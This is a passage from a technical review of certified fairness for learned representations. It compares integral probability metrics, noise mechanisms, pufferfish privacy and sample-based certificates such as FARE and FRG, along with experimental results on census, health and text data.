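At β = 1, the averages of a function in the class cannot differ by more than 1, whatever the distributions are. In 60 dimensions, a measured distance of 0.01 lowers this limit to 0.86 at best, and a constant c of 1.2 would remove even that improvement. No dataset could show that a distance is as small as 10⁻³². The linear bound does not help with a language model either, because it requires a predictor with more than 2,000 orders of well-behaved derivatives.

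The Wasserstein distance gives a linear bound for the same Lipschitz predictors in any dimension. The ReLU IPM is much easier to estimate from a sample because its test class is small, but for predictors below the smoothness limit, the weaker exponent in the theorem's bound cancels that advantage.

### A gap in the treatment of fairness functions

Park and colleagues also state their bounds for any Lipschitz fairness function φ, such as the hinge. The proof in their appendix assumes that if φ has Lipschitz constant C, then

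| E φ(g(Z₀)) − E φ(g(Z₁)) | ≤ C · | E g(Z₀) − E g(Z₁) |.

This is false in general. A Lipschitz constant limits how much φ changes between two scores, but it does not let us bound the difference between the groups' averages of φ by using only the difference between their average scores. Let φ be the absolute value, give everyone in group 0 a score of 0, and give half of group 1 a score of 1 and the other half −1. The average score is 0 in both groups, so the right-hand side is 0, but the average absolute score is 0 in group 0 and 1 in group 1.

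A weaker result still holds if g has β of at least 1. Then g and φ(g(z)) are both Lipschitz, and the theorem applies to the combined function with β = 1. But a corner in φ can remove any further smoothness, so the exponent is 2/(d + 3) however smooth g is. With the hinge and a smooth nonlinear predictor in 60 dimensions, the guarantee is the 0.86 in the table instead of a small multiple of 0.01. If φ is smooth, like the sigmoid, the combined function keeps the smoothness of g and the better bound holds up to a constant. The theorem still doesn't cover the ordinary parity gap, because a threshold isn't Lipschitz.

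### Adding noise to Z

The other remedy puts no condition on the predictor. The producer adds Gaussian noise to Z, with standard deviation σ in every coordinate, and releases only the sum.

Take any yes/no rule, and let A be the set of representations on which it outputs 1. Without noise, the output jumps at the edge of A. With noise, a person whose original representation is z gets a 1 with some probability p(z), and this probability changes gradually with z. To see how gradually, compare two people whose representations are a distance r apart. Their noisy representations follow two bell curves with centres r apart, and the total variation between those curves is

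2Φ(r/2σ) − 1,

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard bell curve. As a function of r, this rises most steeply at r = 0, where its slope is 1/(σ√(2π)). Hence

| p(z) − p(z′) | ≤ ‖z − z′‖ / (σ√(2π)).

So p has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1/(σ√(2π)), whatever A looks like. The rule's advantage on the noisy representations is the difference between the group averages of p, and the Wasserstein bound L · W applies to it. Since this holds for every rule,

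TV(noisy P₀, noisy P₁) ≤ W / (σ√(2π)) ≈ 0.4 · W/σ.

W is the distance before the noise. The bound doesn't depend on the dimension of Z, because only the direction between the two people's representations matters. Bounds of this kind are well known in information theory. *Dissipation of information in channels with input constraints* (2014) derives one by pairing points from the two distributions, and *Benefits of Additive Noise in Composing Classes with Bounded Capacity* (2022) includes a version for any noise density, whose constant depends on how much the density changes when shifted slightly.

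For the two points 0.01 apart, noise with σ = 0.1 gives a bound of 0.04, which is almost exactly the true total variation. A predictor that could identify everyone's group before the noise was added now has a balanced accuracy of at most 52%. The bound also removes the problem of units, because shrinking Z tenfold before adding the same noise destroys information that rescaling afterwards cannot restore.

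The guarantee assumes one noisy copy per person. If a service draws fresh noise every time it encodes the same photograph, an attacker can average the results. Averaging 100 copies reduces the effective σ to 0.01, and the advantage for the two points can then reach 0.38.

With noise added, the theorem on very smooth predictors also becomes useful for yes/no rules, because for any such rule the function p satisfies the theorem's derivative condition with B = 1/σ. A small sigmoid IPM before the noise therefore limits every rule applied after it, but the bound has the same enormous constant. The Wasserstein distance gives a bound with a constant of 0.4/σ.

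### What the noise costs

Gaussian noise blurs useful signals as much as sensitive ones. Suppose people who repay a loan and people who default sit at two points in another direction of Z. With σ = 0.1, a lender can still tell them apart with 99% balanced accuracy if the points are 0.5 apart, but with only 69% if they are 0.1 apart. The encoder therefore has to make useful distinctions much larger than σ while keeping the sensitive groups close together on that scale. The noise also limits the total information. If Z has 60 dimensions and lies within distance 1 of the origin, its noisy version can carry at most about 42 bits about the input.

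An encoder with W = 0.01 needs noise with σ = 0.08 for a bound of 0.05. At W = 0.1, the same bound requires σ = 0.8, which is nearly the whole radius of the space, so noise can supplement good training but can't replace it.

Gitiaux and Rangwala (2020), in *Learning Smooth and Fair Representations*, tested encoders with a noise step. Their training procedure directly estimates the total variation between the noisy groups, rather than the Wasserstein distance. This is possible because each sample point follows a known normal distribution once noise is added. They compared the procedure with two methods that train the encoder against an adversarial network, called the auditor. After training, they fitted a new predictor to recover the sensitive attribute. One dataset was synthetic, with each group forming a rolled-up sheet in three dimensions, and the other contained small images of shapes,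 with the shape as the sensitive attribute. The figures are medians over 100 runs.

| Data | Method | Gap the auditor measured | Gap the new predictor achieved | Reconstruction error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rolled sheets | Adversary, cross-entropy loss | 0.05 | 0.79 | 0.09 |
| Rolled sheets | Adversary, L1 loss | 0.04 | 0.80 | 0.02 |
| Rolled sheets | Gaussian noise | 0.08 | 0.13 | 1.19 |
| Shape images | Adversary, cross-entropy loss | 0.02 | 0.54 | 0.01 |
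| Shape images | Adversary, L1 loss | 0.06 | 0.39 | 0.01 |
| Shape images | Gaussian noise | 0.14 | 0.20 | 0.01 |

The noise brought the auditor's figure much closer to what an outsider could achieve. It also made the input far harder to reconstruct on the rolled sheets, but did no measurable harm on the images. Even with noise, the new predictor exceeded the auditor's figure by about 0.05, so that figure was an estimate, not a certificate. In a test of income prediction from census data, the noisy encoder gave a worse trade-off than the adversarial methods when the parity gap was small and a better one when it was large.

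Their theoretical guarantee needs far more noise than the Wasserstein bound. If all representations lie within R of the origin and the groups contain n₀ and n₁ people, the average error in measuring the total variation is at most

2 exp(R²/2σ²) · (1/√n₀ + 1/√n₁).

This doesn't depend on the dimension either. With 10,000 people in each group, it is about 0.07 when σ equals R and about 10²⁰ when σ is a tenth of R.

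### Protecting the few who stand out

A limit on the advantage can still leave a few people exposed. Suppose everyone in group 0 and 99% of group 1 have z = 0, while the remaining 1% of group 1 have z = 1. The Wasserstein distance is 0.01, so noise with σ = 0.1 again keeps every predictor's advantage below 0.04. But anyone whose noisy value is close to 1 almost certainly belongs to group 1.

Pufferfish privacy, a generalisation of differential privacy, limits the advantage of every predictor, including those outside the class. It is defined for pairs of secrets that an observer should not be able to tell apart, such as S = 0 and S = 1. The probability of each possible output under one secret must be between e^(−ε) and e^ε times its probability under the other. No predictor's advantage can then exceed (e^ε − 1)/(e^ε + 1), about 0.05 for ε = 0.1. The condition also limits what any single output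 reveals about the secret.

*Pufferfish Privacy Mechanisms for Correlated Data* (Song, Wang and Chaudhuri, 2016) introduced the Wasserstein mechanism, the first method that achieves this for any choice of secrets. It uses the ∞-Wasserstein distance W∞, which is the longest distance any mass moves under the plan that keeps that longest move as short as possible. The ordinary distance W instead averages the distance moved over all the mass. The mechanism adds Laplace noise with scale W∞/ε. In the example, W∞ is 1, a hundred times W, so with ε = 0.1 the noise has a scale of 10, which overwhelms any distinction the encoder makes between 0 and 1.

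The mechanism was originally designed to release statistics about people whose data are correlated. In one example, a producer publishes the number of flu cases among four people in close contact and wants to hide whether Alice is ill. If she is, others probably are too, so higher counts become more likely. Turning one distribution of counts into the other requires moving no probability mass farther than 2, so noise of scale 2/ε is enough. A standard method that protects the whole group would use noise of scale 4/ε. Song and colleagues prove that their mechanism never needs more noise than that method.

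Later work has tried to reduce the drawbacks of setting the noise by the longest move, W∞. *Rényi Pufferfish Privacy* (2023) extends the mechanism to Gaussian and other noise under a relaxed definition of privacy, but still uses W∞. *Sliced Rényi Pufferfish Privacy* (2025) replaces W∞ with a measure that compares distributions along one direction at a time. *Rényi Pufferfish Privacy with Gaussian-based Priors* (2026) says the W∞ mechanisms are often too conservative. Modelling the shape of the distributions let its method use 48.9% less noise on average than a recent alternative in tests on three datasets.

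All of these methods require some knowledge of the distributions. Song and colleagues have the producer list the plausible distributions and use the largest W∞ that any of them gives. If the true distribution is not on the list, but no probability within either group is off by a factor of more than e^Δ, the guarantee weakens only from ε to ε + 2Δ. A sample alone is not enough to determine W∞, because one person far from everyone else can raise it, and that person may not be in the sample.

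## How is a certificate computed from a finite sample?

The bounds so far assume that the producer knows the distance between the two groups' distributions. In practice, the producer has only a finite sample of representations and often uses a training algorithm to search for the function that best separates the groups. The sample may differ from the population and the algorithm may miss the best function, and these two errors need different remedies.

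### Sampling error

Suppose the producer fixes an encoder, draws n new people from each group and computes the IPM between the two samples. On average, this sample value is at least as large as the true one, because the maximum also picks up chance differences between the samples. If no function in the test class varies by more than 2 over the representation space, replacing one person changes the sample value by at most 2/n. McDiarmid's inequality, a standard result about quantities that no single observation can change much, then gives, with 95% confidence,

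IPM ≤ sample IPM + 3.5/√n.

The condition holds for the Wasserstein distance and the ReLU IPM if all representations lie within distance 1 of the origin, and for MMD if the kernel never exceeds 1. With 10,000 people per group, the extra term is 0.035. The inequality holds in any dimension, so its usefulness depends on how far the sample value exceeds the true value.

For MMD the overshoot is small. If the groups have identical distributions, the sample MMD averages at most √(2/n), or about 0.0014 for a million people per group. Sriperumbudur and colleagues point out that this n^(−1/2) rate does not depend on the dimension of Z. Park and colleagues prove the same rate for the ReLU IPM. They show that, for some constant c, the sample value lies within c/√n + ε of the true one with probability at least 1 − 2 exp(−ε²n/16).

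The Wasserstein distance converges much more slowly. *Sharp asymptotic and finite-sample rates of convergence of empirical measures* (2017) shows that the distance between a d-dimensional distribution and a sample of n points from it shrinks only as n^(−1/d). For a million points, n^(−1/d) is 0.01 in 3 dimensions, 0.18 in 8 and 0.79 in 60. Reducing it to 0.1 in 60 dimensions would take 10⁶⁰ points.

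The constants do not make the estimate accurate, as a direct calculation shows. Let both groups be uniform over the ball of radius 1 in 60 dimensions. A ball of radius 0.74 has 0.74⁶⁰ of that volume, about 14 billionths. With a million people in each group, the chance that anyone in group 1 lies within 0.74 of a given person in group 0 is therefore at most 1.4%. Almost all the mass has to move at least 0.74, so the sample distance averages at least 0.73, although the true distance is 0. A producer who used 0.73 as W in the noise bound 0.4 · W/σ would need σ = 2.9 to certify an advantage of 0.1. That is nearly three times the radius of the ball.

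The same paper shows that the rate depends on the distribution's intrinsic dimension, which can be far lower than the number of coordinates, so representations with more structure need fewer samples. If an encoder's 60-coordinate outputs lie on a three-dimensional surface, a million points are plenty. The producer does not need to know the intrinsic dimension in advance, because the sample distance will be small and the inequality above still holds. Another option is the max-sliced Wasserstein distance, which compares the groups along the single direction that separates them most. *Concentration of the bootstrap empirical process, with applications to statistical inference* (2026) analyses this distance with the same tools as other IPMs. However, the distance directly limits only predictors that depend on one linear score.

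### Search error

A certificate needs an upper bound on the IPM, but a search that doesn't find the best function gives only a lower bound. Treating that lower bound as a certificate is dangerous because a worse search gives a smaller value, which makes the representation look safer.

MMD avoids the problem because it has a closed form and requires no search. The Wasserstein distance between two samples of equal size can be safely bounded from above by pairing each person in group 0 with a different person in group 1. The average distance within the pairs is an upper bound on the sample distance, even if the pairing is poor. During training, however, researchers often approximate the distance with a critic, a neural network trained to find the best test function, which gives a lower bound.

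The ReLU IPM has no closed form. Park and colleagues adjust θ and μ by gradient steps, which often end in a local optimum, so they start from several random points and report the largest value. More starting points can raise that value but don't guarantee that it is the maximum. Jovanović and colleagues raise the same objection to the sigmoid IPM, whose guarantees assume that gradient training has found the optimum.

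Testing a trained adversary on new data does not solve this. Suppose a producer trains an adversary, freezes it and applies it to 10,000 new pairs, each with one person from each group. The difference between the two outputs in a pair is −1, 0 or 1, a range of 2. Hoeffding's inequality limits how far the average of m independent values with a known range is likely to stray from the true mean. At 95% confidence, the half-width of the interval is

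2 · √( ln(2/0.05) / (2 · 10,000) ) ≈ 0.027.

If the average difference is 0.05, this adversary's advantage is at most 0.077. A million pairs would shrink the half-width to 0.0027 but would still give no information about adversaries that the producer did not train. In Gitiaux and Rangwala's tests on rolled sheets, the real leak would have been more than 0.7 away from a narrow interval around the adversarial auditor's figure.

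### FARE: bounding the best adversary cell by cell

Jovanović and colleagues avoid the search by restricting the encoder. Their method, FARE, trains a decision tree that sorts people into k cells by attributes such as age and education, and everyone in a cell gets the same representation. The training criterion favours splits that separate the labels of the intended task but leave the sensitive groups mixed within each cell.

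A predictor can then do no more than assign an output to each cell. The best adversary picks whichever group is more likely to produce that cell. If P(i) is the share of the population in cell i, Bayes' rule gives

best balanced accuracy = Σᵢ P(i) · max( P(S=0 | i) / 2P(S=0), P(S=1 | i) / 2P(S=1) ).

FARE bounds the unknown quantities in this formula in three steps:

1. The Clopper–Pearson interval, an exact confidence interval for a proportion, bounds the group sizes P(S=0) and P(S=1). The training data are safe to use here because the encoder has no influence on group sizes. The allowed error probability is 0.5%.
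2. The same kind of interval bounds the maximum in each cell, using validation data that played no part in training. The k cells share an error probability of 4%, so all their bounds hold at once.
3. The method averages the cell bounds over a separate test set and adds a Hoeffding margin, with an error probability of 0.5%.

The errors add up to 5%. If S* is the resulting limit on balanced accuracy, the certificate is 2S* − 1, and it applies to every predictor.

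The codes a, b and c from the first section show how large this effect is. Suppose the groups are the same size, the producer has 40,000 training, 10,000 validation and 10,000 test records, and all sample proportions equal the true ones.

| Code | Share of people | Success rate of the best guess | Upper limit from the sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.4 | 0.625 | 0.65 |
| b | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.53 |
| c | 0.3 | 0.667 | 0.70 |

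The upper limits average 0.629, and the Hoeffding margin adds 0.003. The certificate is therefore about 0.26, against a true total variation of 0.2.

More cells preserve more information but leave fewer people in each, which widens the intervals. In one of the paper's settings, raising the maximum number of cells from 3 to 50 increased accuracy on the intended task from 78.6% to 81.2%. The certificate rose from 0.138 to 0.303, even though the parity gap of the classifier trained on the representations fell from 0.081 to 0.058.

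On a dataset of health records, a classifier with a parity gap of 0.262 had a certificate of 0.391. Jovanović and colleagues trained 24 other classifiers on the same representations, half of them to be as unfair as possible, and all had parity gaps below the certificate. The difference between 0.262 and 0.391 comes partly from statistical caution and partly from the first classifier not being the most unfair one possible. The certificates were looser when the paper reused health representations for five new tasks. They ranged from 0.48 to 0.73 where the measured gap was at most 0.20.

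The procedure works for any encoder with finitely many outputs, but finding a good encoder is harder. When Jovanović and colleagues replaced the tree with ordinary clustering, which ignores fairness, both the measured gaps and the certificates were much worse.

### FRG: testing one trained adversary

Luo and colleagues designed FRG (Fair Representation learning with high-confidence Guarantees) to keep representations continuous and let the producer choose the threshold. FRG takes as inputs the largest acceptable parity gap ε and an error probability δ. It sets aside a tenth of the training data for a final test and uses the rest to train an encoder that should pass it. During training, FRG predicts the test's outcome and doubles the predicted bound, because reusing the same data makes the prediction too optimistic.

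Next, the method freezes the encoder and trains an adversary to predict S from Z. It applies the adversary to pairs from the reserved data and computes a confidence interval for the difference between the groups. If the whole interval lies between −ε and ε, FRG returns the encoder. Otherwise it returns "No Solution Found". It does not try another encoder on the same reserved data, because repeated attempts would eventually pass a bad encoder. With ten independent attempts, each with a 10% chance of wrongly passing, the chance of at least one wrongly passing would be 65%.

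The adversary's target comes from an identity. Let Ŷ be its output, a and b the rates at which it outputs 1 in groups 1 and 0, and π the share of group 1. The average output is πa + (1 − π)b, so

Cov(Ŷ, S) = πa − π[πa + (1 − π)b] = π(1 − π)(a − b).

The variance of S is π(1 − π). Hence

parity gap = |Cov(Ŷ, S)| / Var(S),

and the adversary with the largest absolute covariance also has the largest parity gap.

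The two papers used these data and settings:

| | FARE | FRG |
|---|---|---|
| Data and sensitive attribute | Census income data for California (165,546 training records) and the whole US (1,429,070), by sex; health records (174,732), by age above or below 60 | Adult census data (41,000 people) and health records (55,000), by gender; California income data (195,000), by marital status in five classes |
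| Confidence | 95% | 90% |
| Threshold | None; the method outputs a bound | 0.04 to 0.16 for gender; 0.16 to 0.48 for marital status |

Luo and colleagues ran each setting 20 times with different training sets. The parity gap stayed below the threshold in at least 90% of runs, as intended, and FRG returned an encoder at least 90% of the time. Four of the six comparison methods met the threshold on validation data but often exceeded it on test data, which shows why the reserved data matter. FARE also kept its gaps low, but its certificates were often several times the threshold.

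Twenty runs are weak evidence that the violation rate is at most 10%, because even with no violations, the true rate could be as high as 14% at 95% confidence. Luo and colleagues also measured violations with trained networks, so if these networks tend to miss some kind of leak, neither the test nor the count of violations would reveal it.

### The optimal adversary and the t-test

FRG's proof assumes the best possible adversary. Luo and colleagues acknowledge this and approximate that adversary with a network trained in the usual way to predict S. The approximation can fail even if Z contains no hidden pattern, because when the groups are unequal, predicting S accurately is a different goal from maximising covariance.

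Suppose group 1 makes up 67% of the population, as the larger gender group does in the Adult data. An encoder outputs two codes equally often, and the share of group 1 is 77% among people with the first code and 57% among those with the second. The most accurate predictor guesses group 1 for everyone, so its advantage is 0. A predictor that outputs 1 only for the first code has an advantage of 0.23. A predictor that outputs the unrounded probabilities, 0.77 and 0.57, has an advantage of only 0.05. The producer can avoid this mistake by weighting the groups equally in training, but a better adversary may still exist.

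The interval comes from Student's t-test. Its half-width is t · s/√m, where s is the standard deviation of the differences in the m pairs and t depends on the confidence level. This formula assumes the average difference is roughly normally distributed, which is true only for large samples. Luo and colleagues tried Hoeffding's inequality, which needs no such assumption, and found it too conservative. In the Adult data, the reserved tenth contains about 2,500 people, enough for about 800 separate pairs. Hoeffding's half-width at 90% confidence is then 0.087, so no encoder could pass at ε = 0.04 or 0.08, even with a measured gap of zero.

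With the t-test, an adversary that outputs 1 for half of each group gives a half-width of 0.041, so passing at 0.04 requires outputs that vary less. If the adversary always gives the same answer, s = 0 and the interval shrinks to the point 0. The test is therefore easiest to pass when the adversary has learned nothing, whether because the encoder removed the information or because training failed.

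The normal approximation is a smaller concern than a weak adversary. If an adversary had a gap well above 0.04, 800 pairs would usually include dozens of people who reveal it, and the approximation would be reasonable. Adding more pairs does not compensate for a weak adversary, because FRG gives an approximate confidence limit only for the adversary it trains. That limit is a certificate for all predictors only if the adversary is optimal.

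An earlier version of the method, from *Learning Fair Representations with High-Confidence Guarantees* (Luo, Hoag and Thomas, 2023), did not need an adversary. It used the mutual information between Z and S, which measures how much knowing Z reduces uncertainty about S. A small enough value limits the parity gap of every predictor. This value can't be computed exactly for a typical encoder, so the method bounds the information that Z carries about X and S together, which includes everything useful in Z. To limit the parity gap to 0.2 on the Adult data, this total had to stay below 0.0044 nats (about 0.006 bits). When Luo and colleagues later tested this version, the gaps stayed near zero but the representations predicted income poorly, so the 2025 method uses an adversary instead.

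### Why passing a two-sample test is not a certificate

Some methods check a representation with a two-sample test. The test rejects the hypothesis that both groups have the same distribution only if the samples differ by more than chance would explain. Its power is the probability that it rejects this hypothesis when the distributions differ. *MMD-B-Fair* (Deka and Sutherland, 2023) trains an encoder to give an MMD test low power for the sensitive attribute and high power for the attribute that the representation should predict.

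They use the power of a block test, which splits the sample into b blocks, estimates MMD² in each and averages the results. With V as the variance of one block's estimate, the power is approximately

Φ( √b · MMD² / √V − t ),

where t is 1.64 if the test may raise a false alarm 5% of the time. Training minimises this power for the sensitive attribute minus the same quantity for the target attribute. The ordinary MMD test finds its threshold by repeatedly reshuffling the group labels, which is slow, and training against it rarely brought the power below about one half. Deka and Sutherland also take the highest power over several kernel widths, so that the encoder cannot hide the attribute at a scale that a single kernel would miss.

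Low power means that a test on a sample of a given size will probably miss the difference, but a test on a larger sample may still find it. If the first term in the formula is 0.5, the power is 13%. With the same encoder and a hundred times as many blocks, that term becomes 5 and the power exceeds 99.9%.

In Deka and Sutherland's experiments on the Adult data, two-layer networks trained on the representations could predict gender no better than 50% of the time. With the version of their method designed for demographic parity, an MMD test using a newly trained kernel and 64 samples at a time still detected a difference between the groups more often than chance at every strength of the fairness penalty. A second version, which compares the groups separately for each value of the target, made them much harder to distinguish.

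Unlike a two-sample test, a certificate starts from the hypothesis that some predictor has an advantage above ε, and the data must rule this out. If 64 pairs give a measured difference of exactly zero for one fixed yes/no predictor, a two-sample test based on that predictor would detect no difference, but Hoeffding's 95% interval would still allow an advantage of up to 0.34. Collecting less data therefore makes a certificate harder to obtain, even though it makes the two-sample test easier to pass.

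A failure to reject becomes informative if the producer knows how small a difference the test can reliably detect. *Concentration of the bootstrap empirical process, with applications to statistical inference* proves that an MMD test can detect, with a stated probability, any MMD above a constant divided by √n. A producer who knows that constant can use a failure to reject to put an upper bound on the MMD, but the bound still applies only to functions whose kernel norm is known.

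## How well do trained encoders hide protected attributes?

Adding an IPM to an encoder's training usually narrows the parity gaps of the classifiers that later use the representation, often by half or more, and lowers accuracy by up to about three percentage points. In few of these experiments did researchers try to recover the attribute itself. When they did, with text classifiers, a small probe still recovered it most of the time.

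### How the distance enters training

Training adjusts the encoder to minimise

error + λ · IPM(P₀, P₁),

with the distance estimated from each batch of training records. The number λ sets how much error the producer will accept for a smaller distance. Without the error term, a useless constant encoder would score best. Researchers usually train encoders at many values of λ, plot accuracy against the parity gap, and compare methods by the resulting curves.

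Kim and colleagues use two versions of the error. In supervised training, it is the error of a classifier that predicts a known label from Z and is trained together with the encoder, so the encoder can discard information that isn't needed to predict the label. In unsupervised training, a second network, the decoder, reconstructs the input from Z, and the error measures how much the reconstruction differs from the original. Consumers later train their own classifiers on Z while the encoder stays fixed. Unsupervised training is harder because reconstructing the input means keeping the columns that correlate with S, but it suits a producer who doesn't know what the consumers will predict.

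The choice of metric determines how much computation each training step takes. The Wasserstein distance requires the best test function for the current encoder, which has no simple formula. Training therefore alternates between a few steps that improve the critic network and one step that changes the encoder to reduce the difference the critic measures. The critic's Lipschitz constant must also stay near 1, which programmers enforce by clipping the critic's weights to a small range or by penalising steep slopes. Clipping limits the constant but rarely to exactly 1, so the critic's output is at best the distance multiplied by an unknown factor. The sigmoid IPM needs the same alternation, but its critic is much smaller, with only 61 parameters for a representation with 60 coordinates.

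MMD needs no critic because it can be computed from the pairwise similarities between records, about 131,000 of them for a batch of 512. The encoder can reduce this value directly.

MMD was also among the first metrics that researchers used this way. Christos Louizos and colleagues added an MMD penalty to an encoder and decoder in *The Variational Fair Autoencoder* (2015). In 2016, Edwards and Storkey trained an encoder against a network that predicted S, and in 2018 Madras and colleagues developed that approach with a different loss for the adversary. In *Exploiting MMD and Sinkhorn Divergences for Fair and Transferable Representation Learning* (2020), Oneto, Donini and colleagues trained one encoder on several tasks at once while constraining either the MMD or the Sinkhorn divergence between the groups. They also proved bounds on how well the representation transfers to new tasks. The Sinkhorn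 divergence is a smoothed relative of the Wasserstein distance that can be computed by repeatedly rescaling a matrix, so it needs no critic either.

### The sigmoid IPM with five kinds of predictor

Kim and colleagues tested in 2022 whether a critic as small as a single sigmoid is enough. They used three datasets:

- Adult contains US census records. The label is an income above $50,000 and the sensitive attribute is gender.
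- COMPAS contains criminal records from Florida. The label is reoffending within two years and the sensitive attribute is race.
- Health contains hospital and insurance records. The label is an index of the risk of death within ten years, and the sensitive attribute is whether the patient is above or below 70.

The test sets contain 15,060, 1,851 and 14,287 people. After unsupervised training, the researchers fixed the encoder and trained five kinds of predictor on Z: a linear model, a kernel machine with a Gaussian kernel, and three small neural networks. They averaged the results over five runs and compared them with those of the adversarial method of Madras and colleagues, whose critic is a larger network. On COMPAS, the sigmoid IPM gave clearly better trade-offs with all five predictors.

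They also trained classifiers for other tasks, at settings where the two fair methods had similar accuracy. The first five rows of the table are medical conditions in the Health data, labeled with the dataset's own codes. The classifier for these was the kernel machine. ACSIncome is a newer version of Adult, and Toxicity consists of Wikipedia comments encoded as vectors by the language model BERT. The classifier for these two was a small network. Each cell gives the accuracy and then the parity gap.

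| Task | No fairness penalty | Madras and colleagues | Sigmoid IPM |
|---|---|---|---|
| NEUMENT | 0.759, 0.302 | 0.730, 0.170 | 0.728, 0.138 |
| MSC2A3 | 0.665, 0.110 | 0.642, 0.103 | 0.646, 0.055 |
| METAB3 | 0.669, 0.093 | 0.662, 0.091 | 0.664, 0.084 |
| ARTHSPIN | 0.695, 0.062 | 0.690, 0.047 | 0.692, 0.036 |
| RESPR4 | 0.730, 0.011 | 0.727, 0.009 | 0.727, 0.003 |
| ACSIncome | 0.716, 0.135 | 0.694, 0.027 | 0.695, 0.017 |
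| Toxicity | 0.802, 0.042 | 0.790, 0.021 | 0.790, 0.013 |

The largest gap was on NEUMENT, where the sigmoid IPM cut it from 0.302 to 0.138 and accuracy fell from 0.759 to 0.728. The older adversarial method achieved four-fifths of that reduction at nearly the same accuracy, so most of the benefit came from penalising the difference between the groups, regardless of the metric. The choice of metric mattered more on MSC2A3, where the adversarial method barely changed the gap and the sigmoid IPM halved it. The RESPR4 results are little help in comparing the methods, because the difference between them is smaller than the gap's standard error, which is up to about 0.008 for 14,287 people in two equal groups.

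The smaller critic also made training easier. The adversarial method took 17% to 21% longer to train, and its results on Adult varied considerably with the learning rate under one common optimiser, while the sigmoid IPM's did not. The sigmoid IPM was also more stable on Adult than the MMD penalty of Louizos and colleagues.

The figure of 0.138 was measured on a kernel machine, but the paper's theorems cover yes/no decisions only for linear predictors. The classifiers were trained to predict medical conditions, not to reveal a patient's age. A classifier trained to reveal age could have a much larger gap on the same representation, as the new predictors did in Gitiaux and Rangwala's tests.

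### The ReLU IPM and its rivals

In 2025, Park and colleagues compared five penalties: the ReLU IPM, the sigmoid IPM, the adversarial method of Madras and colleagues, the test-based MMD method of Deka and Sutherland, and an IPM whose critic is a network with one hidden layer. They used supervised training with three predictors, logistic regression and two networks with 100 hidden units each. The sensitive attribute was gender in two of the datasets, Adult and a Dutch census. The third, Crime, describes US communities. Its sensitive attribute is whether the share of Black residents is high or low, and its label is whether the crime rate is high or low.

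The researchers ran the inner search for the ReLU and sigmoid IPMs from 100 random starting points. The ReLU IPM compared well with the other methods on all three datasets. It beat them on Crime by small margins, but that test set has only 200 communities. With two equal groups of 100, a parity gap has a standard error of about 0.07. Averaging over five random splits, as Park and colleagues did, reduces the error to roughly 0.03, which is still too large to rank methods that perform similarly.

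The clearest difference was that the method of Deka and Sutherland had trouble reducing the gap in average scores below a certain level, however strong the penalty. Park and colleagues don't explain this, but the loss function may be the reason. It penalises the power of a two-sample test, which can hardly fall below the test's false-alarm rate. If the test detects a difference in 6% of samples, and would do so in 5% even if there were no difference, removing the remaining difference hardly lowers the loss. If so, an encoder that penalises MMD itself need not have this problem.

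### Attributes such as age

All these methods compare two groups. A producer who wants to hide age could split people at the median, but this can miss large differences within each half. Suppose a lender approves 20% of people in their twenties and fifties and 80% of people in their thirties and forties, with equal numbers in each decade. Both halves have an approval rate of 50%, so the parity gap between them is zero, although the rate for every decade is 30 points away from the overall rate.

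Kong, Kim and Kim (2025), in *Fair Representation Learning for Continuous Sensitive Attributes using Expectation of Integral*, compare the people at each age with the whole population. If Pₛ is the distribution of Z among people with S = s and P is its distribution among everyone, their expected IPM is

average over s of IPM(Pₛ, P).

For two groups, this gives a multiple of the ordinary IPM. Let π be the share of group 1. Since P = (1 − π)P₀ + πP₁, group 0 differs from the population by π(P₀ − P₁) and group 1 by (1 − π)(P₁ − P₀). The average of the two distances, weighted by group size, is 2π(1 − π) · IPM(P₀, P₁), which is half the ordinary IPM when the groups are the same size.

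For any score in the test class, the expected IPM also limits the mean gap, over all ages, between the average score at each age and the overall average. In the lending example, this mean gap is 0.3. The mean gap can be small even when the disparity is large for a few people. If 2% of applicants are over 80 and their average score is 0.5 below the overall average, they add only 0.01 to the mean gap.

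The difficulty is estimation, because a dataset may contain only one person with a given exact value of S. Kong and colleagues therefore borrow data from people with similar values. For each person i, they give every other person j a weight proportional to

exp( −(Sⱼ − Sᵢ)² / 2γ² ),

where γ is the bandwidth. With a bandwidth of five years and a person aged 40, this expression is 1 for another 40-year-old, 0.61 for someone aged 45, 0.14 at age 50 and 0.0003 at age 60. The estimate compares the weighted sample around each person with the unweighted sample of everyone else, and then averages the distances.

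This requires one IPM for every person in the batch, so training a separate critic for each would be impractical. Kong and colleagues choose MMD because it turns the whole estimate into a formula:

(1/n) Σᵢ √( Σⱼ Σₗ aᵢⱼ aᵢₗ k(zⱼ, zₗ) ).

Here k is the kernel on representations, and j and l run over everyone except i. The weights around i are scaled to sum to 1, and aᵢⱼ is j's weight minus 1/(n − 1). A wide bandwidth blurs real differences between ages, while a narrow one leaves too few people to average over. With the best bandwidth, the error shrinks roughly as n^(−2/5), more slowly than the n^(−1/2) of an ordinary MMD. The theorem does not give the constant in its error bound, so the estimate is not a certificate.

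In simulations with 100 people and a known true value, this estimate was more accurate than estimates made by sorting people into two, three or four bins. Adding bins increased the bias, probably because each bin then held fewer people, so chance differences inflated the MMD.

Kong and colleagues then trained encoders on Adult, with exact age as the attribute, and on Crime, with the exact share of Black residents. Their method had better trade-offs than three methods designed for two groups, which split the attribute in half. On Adult, those methods stopped reducing the mean deviation after a certain point. Adding bins to MMD helped only up to about ten bins on Adult and three on Crime. The new method also did better than both an adversary that predicted the exact attribute and penalties on the classifier's output alone, but it only matched the output penalties on two social-network datasets.

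The main comparison used a linear predictor trained jointly with the encoder and measured fairness by the mean deviation of scores, so it doesn't show how a consumer's nonlinear classifier would behave. Estimates of the mutual information between the representation Z and the protected attribute S provide some indirect evidence, and they favoured the new method at comparable accuracy.

### Text classifiers without attribute labels

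Penalties of this kind require a record of each person's sensitive attribute, which many producers don't have and may not be allowed to collect. *Fair Text Classification via Transferable Representations* (Leteno, Perrot and colleagues, 2025) 
uses a second network's prediction of the attribute instead. Its penalty is the Wasserstein dependency measure, which is the Wasserstein distance between the distribution of two variables' true pairs and the distribution of pairs formed by shuffling one of the variables. It is zero exactly when the two variables are independent. For a yes/no decision and two groups of equal size, it is proportional to the parity gap.

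The method starts from fixed BERT vectors and has three steps:

1. A network learns to predict the sensitive attribute from the vectors. The researchers call it the demonic model, and they fix its weights after this step.
2. A second network learns the intended task. For each text, a critic receives the hidden layers of both networks, in true pairs and in shuffled pairs, and estimates the dependency measure.
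3. The second network adjusts its weights to reduce its own error plus β times that estimate.

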